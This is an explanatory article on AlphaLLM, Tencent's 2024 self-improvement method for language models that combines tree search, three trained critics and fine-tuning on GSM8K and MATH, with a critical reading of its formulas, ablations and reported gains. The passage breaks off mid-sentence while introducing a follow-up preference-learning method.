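# AlphaLLM: Tencent's 2024 attempt to make a language model improve itself through search and critic models

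## What AlphaLLM is and how its training loop runs

AlphaLLM is a method for improving a language model with training material that the model largely writes itself. It gives the model mathematics problems that have no written-out solutions. A tree search explores many ways of solving each problem, and separate scoring models, called critics, pick out the best attempt. The developers then fine-tune the model (continue its training) on these best attempts and repeat the process with the improved model.

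AlphaLLM comes from the AI Lab of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tian, Peng, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced it that April in a preprint, *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*. They revised the paper for NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and released their code. The title names the three parts of the method, which are creating new problems ("imagination"), exploring solutions ("searching") and scoring them ("criticizing").

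### The shortage of worked solutions

Tian and colleagues tested the method on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the much harder MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Among the few people who tried 20 of the MATH problems, a university student who dislikes mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Each set reserves about 7,500 problems for training.

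Every problem in both sets comes with a final-answer label (the correct result) and a rationale (a written solution leading to it). A program can check a model's result against the label. The rationale takes far more work to produce, but ordinary fine-tuning needs it because the model learns by imitating text. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the GSM8K problems after training on full solutions, and 5.2% after training on answers alone. They guessed that their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times more training data to reach 80%. That would be about 750,000 solutions, an impractical number to have people write.

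Researchers including Jie Huang in 2023 and Kaya Stechly in 2024 had questioned whether language models can judge their own reasoning at all. This casts doubt on the obvious approach of having a model write solutions, judge them and learn from the ones it rates highly. Tian and colleagues shared the worry, calling the value of self-refinement on complex reasoning "dubious". They looked to the game of Go for a stronger source of improvement than a model reviewing its own work.

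### What AlphaGo had and language models lack

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on branches that have scored well. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, the network learned from those moves, and the next search started from a better network. AlphaLLM is an attempt to reproduce this cycle with text. Tian and colleagues saw three obstacles to doing so.

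In Go, every game of self-play produces new positions, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. A language model has no opponent, so it needs another source of problems. AlphaLLM generates synthetic prompts by building new questions out of old ones. This only partly replaces self-play, because a reworded question does not become harder as the model improves. The developers described their method of making prompts as relatively simple.

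The moves in Go are also few enough to search. A full-size board has 361 points, and the rules determine which of them are legal moves. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a solution may run to hundreds of tokens, so a tree that branches at every token soon becomes too large to search. AlphaLLM's version of the search, ηMCTS, treats a longer run of tokens, from a few words to several sentences, as a single move called an option.

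Finally, a finished game of Go has a winner, but text usually has no comparable result, because the quality of an essay or a piece of advice is partly a matter of opinion. The developers began with mathematics because a final answer there is either right or wrong. Even so, a model working on a new problem has no answer key, so AlphaLLM uses three trained critics in place of the rules of the game. Of the three substitutions, this one warrants the most caution, because critics, unlike the rules of Go, can give a high score to a wrong solution.

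### Monte Carlo tree search applied to text

To search over text as if it were a game, one needs something to play the part of positions and moves. The position, or state, is the question together with everything the model has written so far. A move, or action, adds more text to the end. The language model is the policy: given a state, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a question $x$ and a solution $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

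$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The transitions are deterministic and known. If the model adds a sentence, the new state is the old state plus that sentence. The reward comes only when the solution reaches a final answer.

MCTS starts from a tree with a single node, the bare question, and repeats a cycle of four phases.

1. **Selection.** The search walks down from the root, choosing one child at each node, until it reaches a node that it can still extend.
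2. **Expansion.** The policy writes a continuation from there, and this becomes a new node.
3. **Evaluation.** The new node gets a score. Programs for board games traditionally did this by playing the game out to the end, often with random moves, and noting who won. AlphaLLM uses its critics, with a smaller model quickly finishing the partial solution so that there is something complete to judge.
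4. **Backpropagation.** The score travels back up the path to the root. Every node on the path updates its average score and adds one to its count of visits.

Selection is where the search decides how to spend its effort. Always following the best average would lock it into whichever branch got lucky early, and trying all branches equally would waste most of the work. The usual compromise is to pick the child $i$ with the highest value of

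$$\bar{v}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the child's average score so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ sets how much the search favours neglected branches. Suppose that a node has had ten visits. Eight went to child A, which averages 0.7, and two went to child B, which averages 0.5. With $c = 1$, A comes to about 1.24 and B to about 1.57, so the search tries B next despite its lower average. If B keeps disappointing, its bonus shrinks with every visit and the search goes back to A.

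### Making a new question

Each round of AlphaLLM begins by generating new questions, following the approach of Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) in *MetaMath*. When they fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2, Meta's openly released model, on more and more solutions to the same GSM8K questions, its accuracy soon levelled off. Accuracy kept rising when they added new questions to the training data.

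Their simplest technique is rephrasing, in which a language model rewords a problem but keeps its quantities. Rewording can spoil a problem, so Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answer both the original and the rephrased questions. It got 76.3% of the rephrased questions right, against 80.7% of the originals, which suggests that most rephrasings didn't spoil the problem. The other technique replaces one number in a problem with $x$, supplies the original answer, and asks for the missing number. These backward questions are more than rewordings, since models trained only on ordinary problems did much worse on them.

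One of the questions in the AlphaLLM paper shows how this works. In its forward form, Sandy's monthly phone bill is ten times her age, in two years she will be three times as old as Kim, and Kim is now 10. How much is the bill? In two years Kim will be 12 and Sandy 36, so Sandy is now 34 and pays 340. To get the backward question, one replaces Kim's age with $x$, adds that the answer to the original question is 340, and asks for $x$. The story is the same, but the solver now has to undo each step:

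$$340 \div 10 = 34, \qquad 34 + 2 = 36, \qquad 36 \div 3 = 12, \qquad 12 - 2 = 10.$$

No person had to write a new problem, and no person has written a solution to this one.

Whoever makes a backward question knows its answer, because it is the number they covered up, and a rephrased question keeps the answer of its original. Yu and colleagues used these known answers to keep only the generated solutions that ended in the right result. AlphaLLM's loop uses the questions without their answers and relies on its critics to separate good solutions from bad. That makes the task harder than necessary for these questions, but it would also let the loop run on questions whose answers nobody knows.

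### From search to fine-tuning

The search comes next, with the question about Sandy as the root of the tree. The policy proposes several ways to begin. One branch might start by calculating that Sandy is 34. A faulty branch might then divide 34 by 3 without first adding the two years, which gives Kim an age that isn't a whole number. Another might reach 12 and stop, giving Kim's age in two years as her age now. If the critics work well, the faulty branches get low scores, and the search spends more of its effort on continuations of the sound one.

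When the search ends, the tree holds many solutions, and the loop needs one. Tian and colleagues considered following the best-scoring child at every step down from the root, but settled on taking the solution whose last node, its leaf, has the highest critic score. A filter then checks that solution as a whole. The outcome reward model (ORM), the critic that judges complete solutions, scores it, and the loop discards the question and its solution together if the score does not exceed a set threshold $\gamma$. What remains is the training set for round $k$:

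$$\mathcal{D}_k = \{(x, y) : \mathrm{ORM}(x, y) > \gamma\}.$$

The filter matters because when a problem is too hard for the model, every solution in the tree may be wrong, and one of them will still have the top score. The threshold doesn't remove a wrong solution that the ORM scores highly, and a wide search is more likely to produce one. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used their own trained scorer to pick the best of many complete solutions. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, probably because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the scorer rated too highly.

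The last step is plain supervised fine-tuning. The developers present each surviving pair as a short conversation, in which a user asks the question and an assistant replies with the solution. They then adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make those solutions more probable, by maximising

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_k} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Only the tokens of the solution count towards this sum, so the model is trained to answer questions rather than write them. Training passes over the data at most three times, and stops early if performance on a held-out portion stops improving. It does not use the rejected branches. More elaborate methods could use them, for instance by showing the model a good and a bad solution side by side, but Tian and colleagues left those for later work.

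The updated policy then starts the loop again with a fresh batch of questions. If the fine-tuning has worked, the model now tends to write at the first attempt the sort of solution it previously needed a search to find, and a search that begins from better first attempts should find still better solutions. The critics were trained beforehand on the policy's own attempts at problems with human-supplied final answers (about 7,500 for GSM8K and 3,000 for MATH), and they are not updated as the policy changes. The developers listed this among the method's limitations, since a critic trained on the old policy's mistakes may be less good at spotting those of the new one.

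The loop ran for only two rounds on GSM8K and one on MATH. For GSM8K, the developers started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and used 6,400 synthetic questions in the first round and 7,900 in the second. For MATH, they started from WizardMath 70B, a model that already specialised in mathematics, and used 5,900 questions. These numbers are small for this line of work. The training set that Yu and colleagues built contains 395,000 examples, and AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. Tian and colleagues suspected that too little data was one reason why their fine-tuned model was still much less accurate without search than with it.

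## How the search and the three critics work

A search over text can branch at every word or only at larger steps, and this choice largely determines how much of the tree it can explore. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* compares three units: the token, the sentence and the option. If the search considers two alternatives at each branching point, a 100-token solution has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions when the search branches at every token. If the solution has five lines and the search branches once per line, there are 32.

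*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a close predecessor of AlphaLLM's method. It fixed the unit of search in advance as either a token or a sentence. Sentences keep the tree manageable, but they are often the wrong size for a move. A line such as "Let us first simplify the expression" commits the solver to almost nothing, yet a sentence-level search would make it a node, score it and branch from it.

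### Options and their stopping rules

The option is a way of letting the size of a move vary. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea to reinforcement learning in 1999. Formally, an option is a triple

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi$ is the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and $\beta$ gives the probability of stopping in each state it reaches. A language model can continue any unfinished solution, so $\mathcal{I}$ hardly restricts anything. The policy is the model itself, writing one token after another, so the stopping rule $\beta$ is the main thing that defines an option.

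On GSM8K, AlphaLLM ends an option at the end of each line. On MATH, it ends an option only after a line that contains a formula or a calculation. The line about simplifying the expression would therefore share a node with the line that does the simplifying.

On GSM8K, an option is therefore a single line, so the search is the same as sentence-level search. Using options changes the search only on MATH. The search trees are shallow on both datasets. A solution written by greedy decoding (answering once, without search) averaged 4.6 nodes on GSM8K and 9.9 on MATH.

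### Choosing a branch

The selection phase picks the child $i$ with the highest value of a formula that Tian and colleagues print as

$$\mathrm{UCB}(i) = w_i + C\sqrt{2\ln\frac{N_i}{n_i}},$$

where $w_i$ is the child's average score, and $n_i$ and $N_i$ count the visits to the child and its parent. They set $C$, the weight on exploration, to 1, or 1.5 for the larger of their two searches on GSM8K. The standard rule, UCB1, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, has $\sqrt{2\ln(N_i)/n_i}$ instead. The only difference is whether the logarithm covers $n_i$.

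In the earlier example, child A had eight of ten visits and averaged 0.7, and child B had two and averaged 0.5. With $C = 1$, the printed formula gives A 1.37 and B 2.29. UCB1 gives them 1.46 and 2.02, which are higher than in the earlier example because UCB1 includes a factor of 2. Both formulas therefore favor B. Suppose the node has had 1,000 visits, split in the same proportions and with the same averages. UCB1 now gives A 0.83 and B 0.76, so it favors A. The printed formula still gives 1.37 and 2.29, because its bonus depends only on a child's share of the visits. If the averages never changed, a search using the printed formula would settle at about 56% of visits to A and 44% to B, however long it ran.

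That would be a serious flaw in a long search, but AlphaLLM's searches were short. Its trees averaged between 55 and 341 nodes, and in this example the two rules still agree after 300 visits. The formula may also be a misprint. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) repeat it in *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS*, a follow-up from the same group, but the passage containing it is almost word for word the same as the original, so they may have copied a mistake.

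### How many children a node gets

Even with larger moves, a language model can continue a solution in endlessly many ways, so the search has to limit the number of children. Earlier tree searches over sentences gave every node the same number. AlphaLLM tries to give more children to nodes where the next step matters more. It measures this with the value function $v$, the critic that estimates from a partial solution how likely the final answer is to be right. The importance of a state $s$ is the largest change in value that any single option $o$ produces:

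$$I(s) = \max_{o} \left| v([s, o]) - v(s) \right|.$$

If every continuation leaves the value about where it was, there is little point in trying many of them.

The developers backed this up with a bound. Let $E$ be the expected distance between the value of a newly sampled option and the value of the nearest child already in the tree. A small $E$ means that another sample would tell the search little. By the definition of importance, every child's value lies within $I$ of its parent's, so the values of all $m$ children span at most $2I$. If they are evenly spread, neighbouring values are at most $2I/(m-1)$ apart. A new value that falls between two of them is at most half that distance from the nearer one, which gives

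$$E \le \frac{I}{m-1}.$$

To keep this within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a node of importance $I$ needs $m = I/\varepsilon + 1$ children. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a node of importance 0.4 gets five children and a node of importance 0.1 gets two. If the first node has a value of 0.5, its children might have values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so any new value between the extremes is within 0.1 of one of them.

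The argument assumes that the children's values are evenly spread and that the new value falls inside their range. The first assumption will often fail because a language model tends to produce many nearly identical continuations, whose values bunch together. The second is more troubling because it rules out a new option that is better than everything found so far, which is what a search is meant to find. The bound gives a reason to link the number of children to importance, but it doesn't guarantee that the search has tried enough children.

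In practice the search multiplies the importance by a constant $\alpha$, rounds down, and keeps the result between a floor and a cap that depend on the depth $t$:

$$n(s_t) = \max\left(c_{\min}(t),\ \min\left(\lfloor \alpha I(s_t) \rfloor,\ c_{\max}(t)\right)\right).$$

The minimum number of children at the root is 10 in the smaller searches. In the larger ones it is 40 on GSM8K and 20 on MATH, so the search tries many ways to start a solution. Below the root, the minimum is 2 on GSM8K and 3 on MATH, and the maximum is 10 on both.

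The developers set $\alpha$ to 1, which is puzzling. If values are probabilities between 0 and 1, importance can never exceed 1, so rounding it down gives 0 or 1. Even adding the extra child from the theoretical formula would give no more than 2, so the minimum would always set the number of children. Every node below the root would then have two children on GSM8K and three on MATH, and the "adaptive" branching would not adapt.

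The paper doesn't state the scale of the values, and the follow-up gives only a hint. Wang and colleagues kept pairs of sibling steps for training only if their values differed by more than 1, and 47,000 pairs passed in one experiment. No pair could pass on a scale from 0 to 1. Some could on a scale from −1 to 1, but the rule as printed would still give the minimum number of children, because it allows a third child only when importance reaches 3. It is therefore unclear how much the branching adapted.

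Later methods have kept the general idea but not this particular rule. Several of AlphaLLM's developers returned to it three months later in *LiteSearch* (2024), which uses a value network to choose which node to extend and how much of the budget to spend on it. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes a more recent method that chooses at each node whether to sample a new candidate or refine an old one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026), adjusting the budget cut the tokens that MCTS used with a small Llama 3.1 model by a third on GSM8K and by half on 500 MATH problems, with almost no change in accuracy. On harder competition problems it cut them by nearly two-thirds, but accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.1%.

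### Keeping the children different

AlphaLLM uses state merging to avoid wasting extra children that represent the same move. For example, one continuation might read "Sandy is 340 ÷ 10 = 34 years old" and the next "Sandy's age is 340 ÷ 10 = 34". Without merging, the search would grow a separate subtree from each. The method is adapted from a technique for board games that groups similar moves together.

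The search "merges" similar options mostly by resampling. Each time the policy samples an option, the search measures its distance from the children already in the pool. If the nearest child is farther away than a set threshold, the new option joins the pool. Otherwise, the policy samples again, up to a maximum number of attempts, after which the search accepts the last sample even if it is a near-copy.

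The distance can come from a language model that classifies two steps as alike or different, or from a simple rule such as edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. Edit distance takes little compute but doesn't account for meaning. The correct step "34 + 2 = 36" and the faulty step "34 − 2 = 32" differ by two characters, while two wordings of the same correct step can differ by twenty. A strict threshold could therefore erase the distinction between a correct step and a faulty one.

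### What the three critics learn

The search depends on scores. Some earlier systems got them by prompting a ready-made language model to rate how promising a partial solution was. Wan and colleagues objected that this fails in any field where the model lacks the knowledge to judge. AlphaLLM instead trains its three critics for the task, starting each from the policy's weights.

They also share training data. The policy generated 50 solutions for each training question, or about 375,000 for GSM8K and 150,000 for MATH. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the label, so nobody had to grade individual steps.

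**The value function** reads the question and a partial solution and returns one number. The developers added a small network on top of the language model that outputs a number at every token, and they use the one at the last token. The training target is the average result of the solutions sampled from that partial solution. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a question that the policy solved in 30 of 50 attempts has a target of 0.6 before any step is written. Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the target.

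**The process reward model (PRM)** takes the partial solution, the latest option and a rubric for judging steps, and returns a written assessment. The developers trained it as they would any other language model, to predict the text of the correct assessment. It is meant to give feedback on the step itself, because a value function trained only on final results is poor at assigning credit or blame to individual steps.

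The PRM is less independent than this suggests. Its labels come from the same samples. A step counts as good if a large enough share of the solutions that continue from it end correctly. If a solver makes a mistake and then takes a valid step, few continuations will recover from the mistake, so the valid step gets a bad label. In effect, the PRM learns to predict whether the solution is likely to end correctly after the step, which is close to what the value function already estimates.

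**The outcome reward model (ORM)** takes the question, a complete solution and a rubric, and returns a written assessment of the whole solution. It is trained on complete solutions labeled right or wrong. On GSM8K it works from the text alone. On MATH it can also run Python, including the algebra library SymPy. If a solution claims that $x^2 + x - 6$ factors into $(x-2)(x+3)$, the ORM can use Python to multiply the factors out instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Python helps less when the algebra is correct but the equation misstates the problem.

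Labelling solutions by their final answer weakens all three critics, because a solution can be right by luck. In the backward question about Sandy, a confused solver could work out that she is 34, divide her bill of 340 by 34, and give the result, 10, as Kim's age. That answer is correct, but the division only recovers the fact that the bill is ten times Sandy's age and has nothing to do with Kim. The critics would learn to rate this reasoning as good.

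### Finishing a solution so that the ORM can judge it

The ORM scores quick completions called fast rollouts. Because the search needs them at every new node, the developers generated them with a smaller model than the policy, which has 70 billion parameters. They used Abel-002-7B, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had specialised for mathematics. It writes four completions per node. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the four together take about 40% as much compute as a single completion of the same length by the policy.

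Having Abel finish the solution saves computation, but the score then reflects Abel's ability to finish it rather than the policy's. Abel may succeed from an opening where the policy would fail, or the reverse. The estimate improves as the solution nears its end, because Abel has less to add.

### Adding up the scores

The score of a new node is a weighted sum of the three critics' outputs,

$$\text{score}(s) = \beta_1\, v(s) + \beta_2\, \mathrm{PRM}(s) + \beta_3 \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \mathrm{ORM}(\tau_j),$$

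where $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_4$ are the four completions. All three weights are 1. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a partial solution that has established that Sandy is 34 and will be 36 in two years. The value function gives it 0.8 and the PRM 0.9. Three of Abel's completions go on to find that Kim is 10, and the ORM gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The fourth stops at 12 and gets 0.2. Their average is 0.7, so the node scores 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.4. A sibling that skipped the two years and divided 34 by 3 might get 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, for a total of 1.2. The search scales the result and passes it back up the tree.

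Tian and colleagues measured the precision and recall of two of the critics. The value function has a precision of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the cases it marked as good were good, and a recall of 0.79, meaning that it identified 79% of the good cases. The PRM is more lenient, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.90. For 1,000 cases of which half are good, these figures imply that the value function would accept 395 good cases and about 87 bad ones. The PRM would accept 450 good cases and about 276 bad ones, which is more than half of all the bad cases.

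The two critics differ even more in calibration. Calibration error, the average difference between a critic's stated confidence and how often it is right, is 0.032 for the value function and 0.375 for the PRM. When the value function gives a 70% chance of success, the true rate is usually close to 70%, whereas the PRM's estimates are off by almost 38 percentage points on average. Part of this may come from the PRM's training. If a step is labeled good whenever more than half of its continuations succeed, the PRM can correctly give 95% confidence that a step is good even though only 60% of its continuations succeed.

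A plain sum doesn't account for these differences. The PRM's errors probably vary from step to step, which can change which sibling is selected. If it scored every step too high by the same amount, the excess would cancel out, because selection only compares siblings. Suppose that the value function gives two siblings 0.7 and 0.5, while the PRM gives them 0.6 and 0.95. Leaving the ORM aside, the second sibling wins by 1.45 to 1.30, even though the value function, the more reliable critic, scored it lower.

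Because the PRM has high recall, the search could instead use it only to discard the steps it rejects, losing about a tenth of the good ones, and rank the rest with the value function. Adding the critics' scores still makes sense if the critics make different mistakes, since one can then correct another. But these critics share their starting weights and training samples, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had to save computing power in the follow-up, they guided the search with the value function alone.

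## What the experiments showed

The developers tested AlphaLLM on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, with Llama-2-70B as the policy. For MATH, they used WizardMath-70B and saved computing power by testing it on only some of the problems, which they picked by a procedure that Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had used in 2023. The PRM and the ORM started from the policy's weights, but the value function started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because a larger model brought no improvement.

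*Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* reports two headline gains. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 92.0%, and on MATH it rose from 20.7% to 51.0%. The lower scores are for the original model with greedy decoding, and the higher scores are for the fine-tuned model with ηMCTS used to choose its answers. Because both the model and the decoding method changed, neither comparison shows how much the model itself improved.

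### Separating search from training

The paper also gives scores for each change on its own.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, ηMCTS | MATH, greedy | MATH, ηMCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 57.8 | 88.9 | 20.7 | 48.7 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 73.7 | 92.0 | 23.6 | 51.0 |

On GSM8K, adding search to the original policy raises accuracy by 31.1 percentage points, and fine-tuning the policy then adds 3.1, for a total of 34.2. On MATH, search adds 28.0 points and fine-tuning 2.3, for a total of 30.3. Counted this way, search accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement on both datasets.

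On GSM8K, how much of the gain is credited to fine-tuning and how much to search depends on which is counted first. If fine-tuning is counted first, it is credited with 15.9 points and search with the other 18.3. The order matters because the two techniques fix many of the same mistakes, and the one counted first gets the credit for those. On MATH the order makes little difference, since fine-tuning adds only 2.9 points even when it is counted first.

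The loop was meant to teach the model to do without search what it could previously do only with search. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned model kept 15.9 of the 31.1 points that search had added, or about half. On MATH it kept 2.9 of 28.0, or about a tenth. MATH had only one round of training, on fewer than half as many questions, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

The GSM8K result is still an achievement for the training. When the developers fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on the 7,500 rationales that people had written for GSM8K, it reached 69.3% without search. AlphaLLM reached 73.7% without any human rationales. Its solutions were good enough to replace the human ones, but this doesn't show that they were better example for example, because AlphaLLM had more questions to learn from (up to 14,300 over two rounds).

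### How large the errors might be

Tian and colleagues published no error bars, citing the high computational cost. Repeating the training would indeed have been expensive, but one can estimate the error that comes from having a limited number of test problems without running anything again. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, start from the usual approximation for the standard error of an accuracy $s$ on $n$ problems,

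$$\mathrm{SE}(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

They replace $n$ with its square root to compare benchmarks of very different sizes. For two scores on the same test, the full $n$ makes more sense. The standard error of the difference between the scores is then the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

On GSM8K, fine-tuning adds 3.1 points to search (standard error 1.1), and the lead over human rationales is 4.4 points (standard error 1.8). Both differences are more than twice their standard error, so they are probably not due to the choice of test problems.

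The MATH result is harder to judge because the paper doesn't give the number of problems in the subset. Lightman and colleagues' procedure leaves 500, but a single run on 500 problems can only produce a score that is a multiple of 0.2. The score of 48.7 must therefore come from a different number of problems or an average of several runs.

If the number of MATH problems was around 500, the 2.3-point gain from fine-tuning with search has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the 2.9-point gain without search has one of about 2.6. Both gains could be due to chance. A 2.3-point gain would need about 3,600 problems to pass the usual 95% threshold. Comparing the two models problem by problem could detect a smaller difference, but that requires their individual answers. The published totals are good evidence that training improved the policy on GSM8K, but weak evidence that it did so on MATH.

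### The comparison with GPT-4

The developers described AlphaLLM's final scores as comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4. In their table, GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K and 42.5% on MATH without a tree search. AlphaLLM scored 92.0% and 51.0%, but it needed a search with hundreds of nodes for each question. GPT-4 did better when it wrote a program to calculate each answer, scoring 94.2% and 51.8%. The 51.8% is the closer comparison for MATH, because AlphaLLM's ORM could also run Python.

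Without search, the fine-tuned AlphaLLM models scored below all seven commercial models in the table, including GPT-3.5, which scored 80.8% on GSM8K and 35.5% on MATH. Both benchmarks have since become too easy for strong models. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90% on GSM8K and that OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on MATH by December 2024.

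### How much the tree adds

Most of the improvement came from search. ηMCTS tries many solutions, uses trained critics to choose among them, and grows a tree instead of writing each solution from scratch. Comparisons with simpler methods help separate the effects of these three features. Self-consistency samples many solutions and takes the most common answer, so it uses neither critics nor a tree. Reranking also samples complete solutions, but keeps the one that the ORM scores highest.

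Tian and colleagues compared the methods using the original policies. They measured computation in nodes, counting each step of a sampled solution as one node.

| Method | GSM8K nodes | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MATH nodes | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 4.6 | 57.8 | 9.9 | 20.7 |
| Self-consistency, 10 solutions | 46 | 67.4 | 99 | 22.5 |
| Self-consistency, 50 solutions | 229 | 75.4 | 499 | 28.8 |
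| Reranking, 10 solutions | 46 | 80.8 | 99 | 34.1 |
| Reranking, 50 solutions | 229 | 87.7 | 499 | 42.0 |
| ηMCTS, smaller search | 55 | 87.0 | 223 | 45.4 |
| ηMCTS, larger search | 230 | 88.9 | 341 | 48.7 |

On GSM8K, a vote among 50 solutions scores 17.6 points higher than a single answer. Letting the ORM choose from 50 solutions instead of taking a vote adds another 12.3 points. Replacing the 50 separate solutions with a tree of about the same size adds only 1.2 points, roughly one standard error. Even that gain may not come from the tree, because the value function and the PRM also guide ηMCTS.

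The tree seems to matter more on MATH. Voting scores 8.1 points higher than a single answer, and reranking with the ORM scores 13.2 points higher than voting. The larger tree search scores 6.7 points higher than reranking, with about a third fewer nodes. This makes sense because MATH solutions have more steps, so there is more to gain from keeping a good beginning and trying different continuations. Still, using a trained ORM to pick the answer helps about twice as much as the tree does.

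Tree search also helps more when the budget is small. With 55 nodes, ηMCTS solved 87.0% of the GSM8K problems, while reranking ten solutions (46 nodes) solved 80.8%. Reranking needed more than 30 solutions to catch up. But using a tree isn't enough by itself, since breadth-first search, which extends a tree level by level, solved only 80.6% with 88 nodes.

On GSM8K, the developers also ran two rounds of training on solutions chosen by reranking, and the policy improved well beyond its starting point. The self-improvement loop can therefore work without tree search, although training on solutions from ηMCTS worked better.

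### What the node count leaves out

These comparisons understate how much compute ηMCTS uses, because a node in its tree takes more compute than a step in a sampled solution. The node count leaves out the four fast rollouts from each new node, the critics' computation, and any continuation that state merging rejects.

The smaller tree search, with 55 nodes, can require up to 220 completions, and the ORM, a model with 70 billion parameters, has to evaluate every one. Reranking 50 solutions requires 50 evaluations, so the tree search can require over four times as many. Reranking also scores slightly higher, 87.7% against 87.0%.

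One experiment suggests how long the completions take. With Abel-002-7B, the small model that normally generates them, the search took 16.8 seconds and scored 87.0% on GSM8K. With Llama-2-70B, it took 38.1 seconds and scored 87.3%. If nothing else changed, the completions accounted for at least 21.3 of the 38.1 seconds. The developers gave no times for reranking, so it is unclear whether search or reranking is faster for a given accuracy.

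### Which parts of the search helped

Tian and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that add or remove one part of a system at a time. On GSM8K they started with a plain tree search that used only the value function and gave every node the same number of children. It scored 79.5%, which is 21.7 points above greedy decoding but slightly below reranking ten solutions. They then added the other parts in turn:

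- Adaptive branching raised accuracy to 84.9%.
- The PRM raised it to 85.9%.
- The ORM with fast rollouts raised it to 86.5%.
- State merging raised it to 87.0%.
- A larger search raised it to 88.9%.

Of the additions, only adaptive branching produced a gain (5.4 points) clearly larger than the likely error. But with the published settings, the branching would hardly adapt, so the gain may instead come from the high minimum number of children at the root, which makes the search try many ways to start a solution.

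The PRM, the ORM and state merging each add between 0.5 and 1.0 points, or about 7 to 13 problems. The standard error of each difference is about 1.3 points, so any of these gains could be due to chance. The developers called the ORM's contribution "more significant" than the PRM's, although the ORM added less.

The ORM adds only 0.6 points in the ablation, but 12.3 points to reranking. Reranking has no other critic, while the search in the ablation already has the value function and the PRM, which can catch many of the same mistakes. The ORM is valuable on GSM8K, but the other critics can largely replace it.

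Changing the number of rollouts or the merging method made little difference. With one fast rollout per node instead of four, accuracy was 85.9%, the same as with no ORM, and with eight it was 86.7%. Four ways of deciding which steps to merge gave between 86.3% and 87.0%. The lowest is slightly worse than not merging, and the highest is the one in the list above. The gain from merging was only half a point, and choosing the best of several settings by their test scores tends to exaggerate a gain.

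On MATH, the search reached 38.8% accuracy when it branched at every sentence and the ORM scored solutions without Python. Letting the ORM check calculations with Python raised this to 44.1%. Then branching at options instead of sentences raised it to 45.4%, a gain about a quarter as large.

The developers also presented options as a way to save effort, because the number of nodes fell from 198 to 148. But their comparison of search methods lists 223 nodes for what appears to be the same search, with the same accuracy of 45.4%. Options cut the number of nodes by a quarter if 148 is right, but increased it if 223 is right. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

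### Learning from the rejected branches

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to use the branches that AlphaLLM discards. Their method, AlphaLLM-CPL (for "curriculum preference learning"), takes a model already fine-tuned with AlphaLLM and trains it further on pairs, each with a better and a worse piece of reasoning.

Some pairs consist of two complete solutions to the same question. Others are stepwise pairs, which come from two children of the same node. In the problem about Sandy's phone bill, both children might follow the line that finds she is 34. One adds two years to get 36, and the other immediately divides 34 by 3. Everything before that point is identical, so the pair shows which step to prefer. In both kinds of pair, the two members must differ in value by the same minimum amount. For one model, 10,000 synthetic questions produced 59,000 pairs of complete solutions in addition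 to the 47,000 stepwise pairs.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method of learning from pairs. For a question $x$ with a better continuation $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, it minimises

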